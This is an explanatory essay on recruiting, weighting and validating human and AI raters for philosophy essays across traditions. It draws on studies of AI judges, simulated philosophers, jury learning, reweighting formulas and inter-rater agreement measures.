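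Organisers usually validate the judge by comparing its scores with human ratings, so the human raters still set the standard for a good judge. Suppose a company tests two AI judges, X and Y, on 100 pairs of essays. In 80 pairs, both essays are of the same kind, and each judge agrees with the human raters on 72 of them. Each of the other 20 pairs contains one essay like A, with its numbered premises, and one like B, the reading of the chariot dialogue. Judge X picks the essay like A in all 20, while judge Y picks the essay like B in 15.

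| Human raters used for validation | Judge X agrees | Judge Y agrees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analytic philosophers who always pick the essay like A | 92% | 77% |
| Philosophers who know both traditions and choose as judge Y does on the 20 mixed pairs | 77% | 92% |

The company would adopt a different judge depending on whom it asked. Cooper and colleagues' ranking of AI models similarly depends on who its main rater is.

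A single agreement figure can also hide a criterion that the judge can't assess. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), an AI judge and a human annotator scored the same 1,238 answers about the culture of the Igbo people of south-eastern Nigeria. They agreed closely on one of the four criteria, with a weighted kappa of 0.83 out of 1. On two others, kappa was about 0.1, and the judge's average scores were roughly ten times the human's. Yet about 90% of the judge's scores on those two criteria were within one point of the human's, which would have looked reassuring by itself. The human had given almost every answer zero, so a judge could stay within a point without recognising what was wrong with the answers.

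### Predicting what ten researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts preferred. The experts were ten researchers in the UK and the US with six months to four years of experience in the field. They came from MATS, a fellowship programme, and Constellation, a research centre. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals.

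Four researchers scored each group of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons where one researcher was highly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 comparisons, and they estimate that other researchers agreed with the label on these 77% of the time.

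The models agreed with the labels between 41% and 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed most often, and the rest were within the range expected from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's margin of error is around 10 points, so Baig and colleagues draw few conclusions about how the models compare.

The test measures agreement with ten people, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is a bad judge of research. Baig and colleagues note that other tests of research judgement use citation counts or experimental results instead. It is also unclear how considered the experts' own opinions were, since they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the humans or the models had enough resources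 to form a considered opinion.

The models' mistakes show that they applied a standard the rubric hadn't asked for. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models kept doing so. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. That is worse than guessing and suggests that it consistently preferred something the experts didn't want, though 18 pairs is a very small sample. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

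Swapping the order of the proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so a judge should see each pair in both orders. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. Models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a researcher liked. A judge shown twenty grades from a scholar of Buddhism might similarly learn to reward any mention of Nagarjuna.

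The method used to build the test from proposals about AI experiments would also work for philosophy essays, but it would have the same main drawback. If organisers kept only pairs of essays on which philosophers confidently agreed, they would probably throw out many comparisons between essays like A and essays like B. An AI judge could then do very well on the remaining pairs without anyone learning how it chooses between traditions.

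### Marking psychology essays

Psychology essays are closer in form to philosophy essays. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test on 761 psychology essays written by 125 students for their degrees at three British universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100. The researchers tried prompts ranging from a one-line instruction to act as an experienced examiner to a full marking rubric with the expected spread of marks. They chose the best prompt for each model by comparing the model's marks with the examiners' on 153 of the essays.

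The AI marks fell in the same degree class as the examiners' 63% of the time for Cambridge essays, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan. The average across the universities is about 50%, but the average across all essays is 44%, because Manchester Metropolitan supplied the most. The higher agreement for Cambridge probably doesn't mean that AI understands its students better, because Cambridge marks had the narrowest range, and a judge that gives every essay a middling mark will often match the examiners when most of their marks are middling too.

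The models marked towards the middle. An essay that examiners had given 75, a solid first, got several points less from every model on average, while one they had given 50 got several points more. The models also gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, though these features often have little to do with academic quality.

If an AI judge compressed every score into a narrower range by the same proportion, the ranking wouldn't change. But if it compressed scores for interpretation more than scores for rigour, interpretation would count for less in the ranking, as it did with the raters who couldn't judge it. The bias towards elaborate prose might instead put analytic work at a disadvantage, by helping a wordy paraphrase of the chariot dialogue beat a short, precise argument.

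The models gave the same or similar marks when they repeated the marking, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were right. Their marks were also much closer to one another's than to the examiners', so if a company had checked Claude's marks against GPT's, the agreement would have made them look much more accurate than they were.

### What the model brings from its training

An AI judge's standard also comes from the texts it was trained on, which probably include far more writing about philosophy in English than in Chinese or Sanskrit. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' opinions cluster around those of younger, liberal people from rich Western countries. Opinions on social questions differ from grades for essays, though, and no published study seems to have tested whether AI judges mark philosophy down for relying on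 non-Western or non-English sources.

The nearest evidence suggests that AI judges can be too generous. In the Igbo study, the judge gave higher marks than the human on the criteria where they disagreed. *DIWALI* (2025) had AI models adapt texts to an Indian setting, and two small AI judges rated the results higher for cultural relevance than five human evaluators did. If this holds for philosophy, the danger for essay B is less that an AI judge would give it a low mark than that it would give a bad version nearly the same mark.

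Preference labels also shape the standard, because models used as judges have usually gone through preference training. A model that learned from crowdworkers' labels to write clear, hedged, well-organised answers may also reward those qualities when it grades. It is hard to tell how much of a judge's preferences come from its training texts and how much from the labels. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help, but usually only the developer can do that.

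### Models posing as philosophers

Organisers might try to avoid the judge's own taste by telling it to answer as somebody else. The best evidence on whether this works comes from studies that asked models to fill in surveys as particular philosophers.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had GPT-3.5 impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey on scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is. Participants rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. For the philosophers, the average simulated and human ratings of a statement differed by a mean of 8.9 points. This is fairly close, although the prompts had told the model each philosopher's position in the debate. But the simulated philosophers' answers varied much less. Their standard deviation was about 12 points smaller, and they clustered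 around a middle value, while the human answers were often spread evenly or concentrated at one end.

Newer models have the same problem as GPT-3.5. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked the models to answer the PhilPapers questions as each philosopher would. The real answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times as much variance as the simulated ones. On ten of the hundred questions, every philosopher that Claude simulated gave the same answer.

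The models also stereotyped specialists. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations the gap averaged 69 points. Four of the models simulated philosophers of biology as more likely than others to hold a biological view of personal identity, by 43 points on average, although the survey found no significant difference. A judge told to grade essay A "as a philosopher of biology" might therefore mark it down for a conclusion that real philosophers of biology are not especially likely to reject.

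Some of the lost variety comes from the set-up. Shi and Haupt had each model give its likeliest answer, so if 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, even a perfectly informed model would answer that all of them do. Their human sample was also about three-quarters North American and had answered only a fifth of the questions. Adding randomness to the models' answers may not fix the problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found, using American opinion surveys, that models could describe a spread of opinion better than they could reproduce it by answering many times. Asking a model how many of 100 Buddhist scholars would prefer essay B may therefore work better than simulating 100 Buddhist scholars, although someone would still have to check the estimate against real scholars.

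Simulated members of the public have similar faults. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with an American survey and found that the simulated people's beliefs fitted together much more tightly than real people's.

More preference training may not solve this problem. Shi and Haupt trained one small model further on philosophers' answers to the 2009 survey. The links between its answers to different questions became more realistic, but the number of questions on which all the philosophers it simulated agreed rose from 7 to 15. They had only 3,434 training examples, so more data might have produced better results.

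None of these simulated philosophers graded an essay. *Jury Duty* (2026) comes closer. It tested six AI judges, three American and three Chinese, on 626 culturally ambiguous items. Each judge rated every item under ten prompts that varied the persona and the language. Organisers could use this design for philosophy, but they would also need ratings from real members of each tradition, because a persona may only shift the scores towards a stereotype.

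### Several judges with different instructions

A company could still try to get pluralism by running four copies of a model, telling each to grade by a different tradition's standards, and averaging the results. This has some merit because the instructions are open to inspection, the judges can grade thousands of essays, and a leading model has probably been trained on more Buddhist philosophy than most analytic philosophers have read. It may well be better than a human pool with no Buddhist scholars at flagging essays that might deserve a second look.

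As a replacement for those scholars it is much weaker, because four copies of a model share most of their blind spots. If the errors of $n$ judges have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging them reduces error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between judges were 0.8 (an invented figure), a panel of four would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and so would a panel of twenty.

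Using models from different companies might lower the correlation, but the Cambridge results suggest it would stay high. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), AI agents generated ideas in groups. Replacing one underlying model with three different ones raised the variety of ideas by 34% and 15% in groups with a hierarchy, but lowered it by 4% in groups of equals.

The company also writes the AI judges' instructions. If it tells the Buddhist judge to reward "respect for tradition", the scores will reflect the company's own idea of Buddhist philosophy. People who work in the tradition should write or correct that judge's instructions, and humans should check each judge separately.

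| AI judge's instructions | Who should check it | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| Grade as an analytic philosopher | Philosophers who publish on the essay's topic | Whether the steps it calls invalid are invalid, and whether it knows which objections are old |
| Grade as a scholar of Buddhist philosophy | Scholars who read the texts in the original, preferably from more than one school of interpretation | Whether it catches invented quotations and bad translations, and tells a strained reading from a good one |
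| Grade as a phenomenologist | Scholars of the philosophers the essay interprets | Whether it rewards a real description of experience or just the vocabulary |
| Grade as a general reader | Several dozen people without philosophical training | Whether they can follow the essays it calls clear |

*VideoNorms* (2025) used roughly this kind of check on an AI judge that graded answers about cultural norms in videos. Expert annotators examined 100 of its gradings for the American context and 100 for the Chinese, and marked 5 and 6 as wrong, respectively. But that judge only had to compare answers with a reference answer, which philosophers mostly can't provide. The people checking a philosophy judge would need to grade the essays themselves before seeing its scores.

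They should also include some deliberately bad essays. For the Buddhist judge, a scholar could rewrite essay B with the same vocabulary and structure but a misreading of the chariot comparison. If the judge scores this version almost as high as the original, it is rewarding essays for sounding like Buddhist scholarship.

At 45 minutes an essay, each scholar would need 75 hours to grade 100 essays and 3,750 hours to grade 5,000. AI judges could therefore save nearly all of the grading time, but the company would still have to find the scholars and ask them again whenever it changed the model.

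## Recruiting a pool, testing it and reporting it

Organisers who need scholars of Buddhist philosophy to grade essays or check an AI judge may start by asking philosophers for names. The Philosophical Gourmet Report, which ranks philosophy departments, found about half of its evaluators this way. Members of its Advisory Board nominated them from research-active staff in their own fields. The other half had filled in earlier surveys. The report's organisers aimed for a balance of area, age and educational background, but acknowledge that many of the evaluators were graduates of the top programmes.

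Referrals change a pool's make-up slowly. Suppose analytic philosophers nominate other analytic philosophers nine times in ten, and everyone else nominates non-analytic philosophers just as often. If an all-analytic committee makes the first nominations, 90% of its nominees will be analytic. The second round of nominees will be 82% analytic, and the third 76%.

### Where to look

A separate search in each tradition should work better. PDCnet's *International Directory of Philosophy* lists more than 31,000 philosophers in over 130 countries, searchable by specialty and location. That is far more than the 7,685 whom the PhilPapers Survey invited, but the directory isn't a census, so it can't be used to work out what share of philosophers work in each tradition. Leiden University's *Centre for Intercultural Philosophy* links to more specialised societies and journals, including the Caribbean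 Philosophical Association, the International Society for Islamic Philosophy and the *Journal of Indian Philosophy*. Recent authors in a specialist journal are a good place to start, because other specialists have already judged their work.

The University of Central Florida's list *Associations & Societies of African Philosophy & Philosophy in Africa* includes both the Society of African Philosophy in North America and the University of Nairobi Philosophy Association. Organisers who contacted only the North American society would probably miss most philosophers in Kenya. The *International Societies* page of the International Federation of Philosophical Societies (FISP) includes associations for French and Portuguese speakers, and invitations to them should be in the members' own language.

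### What a rater has to be able to do

Many people who could judge essay B, the reading of the chariot dialogue, have no doctorate in philosophy. Some work in departments of religion or Asian studies. Others trained in monasteries, where Tibetan scholars can spend more than a decade studying and debating philosophical texts. Organisers will miss fewer of them if they ask about specific skills. They could ask whether a candidate has taught or published on the dialogue, can read it in Pali, the language of its best-known version, and feels able to referee a paper about it. They should also let candidates name more than one tradition.

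A short test can check some of these skills. Each item could pair a sound passage with a copy that contains one planted fault, such as an invalid step, an invented quotation or a mistranslated term. With ten pairs and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses will pass about 5% of the time, and someone who spots 90% of the faults will pass about 93% of the time. Philosophers from any tradition must be able to agree that the faults are faults. If people have to pick the better of two good essays, the test will remove them for disagreeing with whoever wrote the answers.

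### Essays in translation

Some of the best raters for a tradition may not read English easily, so organisers may have to translate the essays. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing machine translation into two Namibian languages, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. Raters will score translations separately for "adequacy" (whether they preserve the meaning of the English) and "fluency" (whether they read naturally).

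Adequacy is especially important when raters will grade the translation, because a good translator may improve the text. Suppose essay B mistranslates a key Buddhist term into English. A translator working into Chinese might recognise the term and use the standard Chinese word for it, which would remove the mistake before the rater saw it. Translators should therefore be told to keep errors, ambiguities and clumsy transitions. Translating the rubric requires the same care, since the nearest word for "rigour" in another language may suggest strictness or formality more strongly than the English does.

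If only the Chinese raters read translations, organisers can't tell whether a difference in grades comes from the raters or the translation. Bilingual raters can help to separate the two. Half of them could read an essay in English and half in Chinese, then swap languages for the next essay. A consistent gap in grades between the versions would then be due to translation.

### When specialists are scarce

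For some traditions, organisers may find only two or three willing specialists. They can ask these specialists to grade only the essays that require their expertise. Suppose three scholars of Buddhism agree to help with 300 essays, of which 60 interpret Buddhist texts. At 45 minutes an essay, each scholar would spend 225 hours grading all 300, but 45 hours grading just the 60.

Organisers can also lower the formal requirements for raters, if they are open about it. The Namibian plan provides for volunteers who support the project, instead of a smaller group with academic credentials. It describes this as a real form of selection bias, and provides for reporting agreement among the volunteers separately from agreement between them and any outside academics. In philosophy, advanced doctoral students could grade the essays, with an established scholar regrading some of them.

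If nobody suitable agrees to grade the essay's interpretation, the essay should have no score for it. A metaphysician who doesn't know the text could give one, but it would probably be near the middle of the scale and would look like a real judgement once averaged in.

### Recruiting to the target or reweighting afterwards

Organisers who have decided what share of the result each tradition should have can recruit raters in those shares. Or they can recruit whoever is available and reweight the scores, counting some people more than others. Reweighting is cheaper but loses precision. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, measures the loss with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. If rater $i$ has weight $w_i$, the effective number of raters is

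$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise average.

Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 84 analytic philosophers, 7 continental philosophers and 9 from other traditions, a mix much like that of the PhilPapers respondents. To make each group count for a third of the result, organisers would weight each analytic rater by 0.40, each continental rater by 4.76 and each of the others by 3.70. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 295, so the weighted pool provides as much information as about 34 equally weighted raters ($100^2/295$).

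Seven people now decide a third of the result, and each counts as much as twelve analytic raters. If one of the seven carelessly scores an essay 20 points too low, the essay's average falls by almost a full point. The same mistake by an analytic rater would lower it by less than a tenth of a point.

Hadfield and Konya (2026) explain in *The Global Representativeness Index* that having too few people from a group reduces precision much more than having too many. Extra people only waste effort, but when there are too few, each is given a large weight, which magnifies whatever is unusual about them. They also describe a compromise, recruiting in proportion to the square root of each group's size. For these three groups, that gives a pool of 62, 18 and 20. The table shows the effective number of raters when organisers reweight 100 raters to one of two targets.

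| Raters recruited (analytic, continental, other) | Reweighted to equal thirds | Reweighted to 84%, 7% and 9% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 84, 7, 9 | 34 | 100 |
| 62, 18, 20 | 74 | 83 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 100 | 47 |

The compromise works fairly well for both targets, so it is attractive when readers are likely to disagree about the right shares. Reweighting barely reduces the effective number of raters when the mismatch is small. If organisers aimed for equal thirds but dropouts left a split of 30, 35 and 35, the effective number would still be above 99% of the actual number.

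These figures assume that all the raters grade the same essays. If each essay goes to three raters drawn at random from the pool of 84, 7 and 9, only about 3% of essays will get one rater from each group. Reweighting can't fix the other 97%, because at least one group won't have graded them. Organisers could assign one rater from each group to every essay, but with 500 essays, each of the seven continental raters would have to grade about 71, or 54 hours' work, while each analytic rater would grade about six essays.

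Kish's formula also leaves out bias. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses an effective sample size that includes it, defined as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same total error. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the continental philosophers who agreed to take part score analytic essays 5 points higher, on average, than continental philosophers as a whole would. If they carry a third of the weight, the overall average is 1.7 points too high, and the effective number of raters falls from 34 to about 17. Recruiting ten times as many raters in the same way would raise it only to about 33, still below the 34 that the original pool would have had without the bias.

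Developers can also reweight preference labels before training. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population with equal numbers of two kinds of rater, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. When a training set had six labels per tweet from the less sensitive raters and three from the more sensitive ones, they copied each of the three so that both kinds had six. A model trained on the adjusted labels estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. The method didn't clearly help with hate speech, which was much rarer in the data.

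The simulation also showed that a standard accuracy score can fail to reveal the problem. Models trained on skewed and balanced pools predicted yes or no with similar accuracy but gave different estimates of how many people would say yes. The simulated raters were typical of their kind by design, but copying seven real continental philosophers' labels twelve times would produce 84 labels that still reflected only seven people's opinions.

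### One average, several scores or a jury

The next choice is how to combine the scores. The table gives invented average scores for two AI systems, P and Q, from the pool of 84, 7 and 9.

| System | Analytic raters | Continental raters | Other raters | Average over all 100 raters | Average with equal thirds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 80 | 50 | 55 | 75.7 | 61.7 |
| Q | 72 | 74 | 70 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

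A single average is easy to use, and a prize or a benchmark may need one, but it hides both the disagreement and the choice of weights. A reader who sees only "P 75.7, Q 72.0" can't tell that two of the three groups preferred Q by a wide margin.

Separate scores for each tradition show the disagreement, but they don't identify an overall winner, so a company can advertise whichever score suits it. They also make averages from small groups look as reliable as averages from large ones. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1.1 points for an average of 84 raters and 3.8 points for an average of seven. A single "continental" score also hides disagreement within the group, such as between a phenomenologist and a critical theorist.

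It helps to report the weight at which the winner changes. In this example, if the continental and other groups share the remaining weight equally, P wins only when analytic philosophers have more than about 71% of the total. Readers can then decide whether that much weight is reasonable, without having to accept the organisers' choice.

Another method is to declare the make-up of a jury. Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed this in *Jury Learning* (2022) for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where a majority vote of all the labels overrides minority groups. The user decides how many seats each group gets. A model predicts how each person in the dataset would label a new comment, and the system repeatedly draws juries with the chosen make-up and reports their typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

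Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the juries implicit in a large toxicity dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. These juries changed 14% of the classifications.

Organisers with enough real grades can use the same idea without predicting anyone's opinion. Suppose 20% of analytic raters, 70% of continental raters and 90% of Buddhist raters prefer essay B to essay A. If organisers repeatedly draw juries of twelve with four seats for each tradition, essay B gets at least seven votes about 71% of the time. If they instead give ten seats to analytic raters and one to each of the other traditions, essay B gets at least seven votes only about 2% of the time, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

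Even with a declared jury, the verdict doesn't show whether the vote was seven to five or twelve to none, so organisers should publish the votes too. The number of seats doesn't show who filled them, and four Buddhist seats could all go to former students of one professor. If a model predicts the jurors' opinions, as in jury learning, it can also get them wrong. The model of Gordon and colleagues predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one aggregate answer, but such a model would have little to learn from a scholar who has graded only ten essays.

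Later work applies similar ideas to the training of language models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes methods that group raters by background or preferences and train a separate reward model for each group, because a single score may oversimplify real differences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each rater a personal reward model, which serves as a potential juror. Each personal model is a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, which saves data. But if almost all the raters are analytic, the shared models may not be able to represent a Buddhist scholar's values well.

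Whichever method they use, organisers should keep every rater's individual scores, since nobody can recover them from an average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another use for these scores, which it calls perspectivist evaluation. Researchers can test whether an AI model predicts each rater's answers or reproduces how often pairs of raters disagree, instead of comparing it with the majority's answer. For an AI judge of philosophy, this would be much more informative than a single agreement figure.

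### Regrading a sample with a second pool

All these methods rely on the people who graded the essays. To test whether the choice of raters decided the result, organisers can ask a second pool to regrade a sample. The second pool should have different training and be recruited differently, but it should see the same essays, rubric and instructions, so that any difference in grades can be attributed to the raters. The sample should include many comparisons between essays like A and essays like B, where the pools are most likely to disagree.

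Some disagreement between the pools is inevitable, because raters disagree even when they come from the same pool. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in 2021, two independent committees at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reviewed the same 10% of submissions and reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again. NeurIPS (2021) reports that in a similar experiment in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced 37.5% disagreement.

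If two pools disagree on 25% of comparisons, the disagreement may be only ordinary noise. The useful figure is how much more often raters from different pools disagree than raters from the same pool.

Suppose organisers draw 200 independent pairs of raters, half with both members from the first pool and half with both from the second. Each pair compares two essays, and its members choose different winners 25% of the time. In another 200 pairs, one rater comes from each pool, and they choose different winners 40% of the time. The excess is 15 points, and its standard error is

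$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{200}+\frac{0.40\times0.60}{200}}\approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6 points. The excess is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. A smaller difference would take more work to detect. For an excess of 5 points, from 25% to 30%, to be twice its standard error, organisers would need about 640 pairs for each rate.

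If a share $p$ of the first pool and a share $q$ of the second prefer a given essay, disagreement between the pools exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly $(p-q)^2$. If this excess averages 0.15 over many comparisons, the shares of the two pools that prefer an essay typically differ by $\sqrt{0.15}$, or about 39 percentage points, which is a much larger difference than "15 points" suggests.

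The standard error formula assumes that the pairs of raters are independent. Twelve raters who all judge the same comparison form 66 pairs, but those pairs share the same essays and opinions, so they contain much less information than 66 independent ones. Organisers who reuse judgements this way should estimate the error by repeatedly resampling the essays and raters.

They should also check whether the final result changes. Disagreements between the pools may cancel out, as many did in Jha's comparison of experts with crowdworkers, or they may always favor the same system. The choice of pool affected the result only if the second pool would have given a different winner, ranking or direction for training.

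### Why high agreement isn't enough

Organisers without a second pool often report that their raters agreed with one another. A study of facial expressions shows why this can mislead. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) compared raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest who had done the same task, labelling the emotions in the same videos. It measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance.

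| Emotion | Cities compared | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 |

When labelling contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well with raters in their own city but not at all with those in the other. A researcher who had used only one city would have thought the labels reasonably reliable. Similarly, two pools of philosophers could each agree among themselves about "rigour" but mean different things by it.

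The figures for awe show the opposite problem. Agreement between the cities was very low, but so was agreement within them, so the cities may not have seen awe very differently. To account for this, Wong and colleagues divide the agreement between pools by the geometric mean of the agreement within them:

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\kappa_1\,\kappa_2}}$$

The result is about 0.69 for awe, 0.91 for sadness and −0.06 for contentment, where 1 would mean the pools differed only by noise. In the philosophy example, if the essays are in random order and each pool picks the first essay half the time, kappa is 0.5 within each pool and 0.2 between the pools, so the result is 0.4.

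*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) defines a related measure, the Group Association Index, as the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with people outside it. In the philosophy example, the index would be 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A value near 1 means raters agree with outsiders about as much as with their own group. *GRASP* (2023) notes that a value below 1 may mean the grouping misses the real pattern of disagreement. For example, philosophers might divide by how they read old texts instead of by whether they call themselves analytic or continental.

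Even agreement between two pools can't prove that they are right, because both may have learned the same mistake.

### Generalizability theory and Rasch models

The second-pool test compares two groups, but organisers with more data can estimate several sources of disagreement at once. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that generalizability theory splits measurement error into separate components for raters, tasks, occasions and so on. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating these components in a small pilot, then using them to calculate how precise different designs would be.

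Suppose a pilot finds that an AI system's score depends partly on the rater's tradition, with a variance of 16, partly on the individual rater, with a variance of 36, and partly on the essay and other noise, with a variance of 400. If the system's essays receive $G$ grades from $R$ raters in $T$ traditions, the variance of the error in its average score is about

$$\frac{16}{T}+\frac{36}{R}+\frac{400}{G}$$

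| Traditions | Raters | Grades per system | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 240 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 1,200 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 48 | 240 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 240 | 2.9 |

Collecting five times as many grades barely reduces the error, and nor does recruiting four times as many raters from the same tradition. Spreading the original twelve raters over four traditions reduces it by more than a third. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use AI judges. When a judge favours some systems over others, adding judges reduces the resulting error, but adding test items doesn't.

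Differences between traditions count as error here only because the score is meant to hold across traditions. If organisers want to know only what analytic philosophers think, they can drop the first term, and a purely analytic pool is the right one.

Many-facet Rasch models deal with a different problem, which is that some raters are harsher than others. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to compare AI models with human raters of hate speech. Applied to essays, the model describes how likely rater $j$ is to give essay $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$ instead of the next score down:

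$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=q_n-(d_i+s_j+t_k)$$

$P(k)$ is the chance of a score of $k$, $q_n$ is the essay's quality, $d_i$ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, $s_j$ is the rater's severity, and $t_k$ is the difficulty of reaching a score of $k$. If one rater is equally likely to give an essay 6 or 7, a rater who is one unit more severe will choose 7 over 6 only about 27% of the time. Because the model estimates severity, it can correct the score of an essay whose raters happened to be harsh.

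This can help when Buddhist scholars grade one kind of essay and metaphysicians another, but only if some raters grade both kinds. Otherwise, no one can tell from the data whether low scores reflect weak essays or severe raters.

The basic model also assumes that a rater is equally severe with every essay. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic when raters are biased towards some of the people they assess. The assumption would be wrong for a philosopher who is generous to explicit arguments but harsh on commentaries. Organisers can add a term for each combination of rater group and kind of essay to estimate this kind of bias. The term measures how far the groups differ, but it does not show which group judges commentaries correctly.

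Sachdeva and Boudol also found that raters can agree strongly even when a scale works badly. AI models agreed closely about whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their use of the five possible answers didn't follow a sensible order. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit like this as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured. If a Buddhist scholar's grades don't fit the model, organisers should find out why before removing them, because different traditions may not share a single scale of "rigour".

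### What to report

Readers need to know who gave a grade to judge it, but published papers often leave out important details about their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. About 90% reported something about recruitment and 87% something about expertise. Only 34% released the instructions that raters had followed, 24% reported language proficiency and 19% described any training for the task. Papers that used people to evaluate AI models reported less than papers that used people to build datasets. Researchers may have handled these steps carefully without reporting them, but readers can't check whether they did.

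The example below describes an invented pool in enough detail for most readers.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36 raters graded 300 essays, with three raters for each essay |
| Training | 29 have doctorates in philosophy, 5 in religious or Asian studies, and 2 trained in monasteries |
| Traditions | 14 analytic, 10 continental and 12 Buddhist, by their own description |
| Languages | All read the essays in English; 9 of the Buddhist scholars can read Pali |
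| Countries | They work in nine countries, none of them in Africa or South America |
| Recruitment route | 20 came through societies and journals, 10 through a directory and 6 through other raters |
| Refusals | 15 of 30 analytic, 10 of 50 continental and 12 of 40 Buddhist philosophers accepted |
| Exclusions | One analytic rater, for grading essays in under two minutes; including that person's grades doesn't change the ranking |
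| Agreement | Raters chose different winners in 25% of comparisons within a pool and 40% between pools |
| Rubric | Three analytic philosophers wrote it, and two Buddhist scholars revised it |

Organisers should also report pay and publish the full rubric. They should report refusals separately for each tradition, because the overall acceptance rate in the example, 31%, does not show that analytic philosophers accepted more than twice as often as continental ones.

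*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) is a good model for reporting exclusions. It used 46 contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. A separate team handled quality control and could remove contractors only for reasons unrelated to the two methods under comparison. The team removed one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. However, one of the permitted reasons was low agreement with other raters. That rule would be risky in philosophy because it could remove everyone from a small tradition.

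The report should name who wrote the rubric, because they can matter as much as the raters. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience grading business cases each wrote their own rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by 3.6 criteria on average. On one case, the three people's scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The comparison covered only ten assignments, but the graders all worked from the same reference answers, which philosophers usually don't have.

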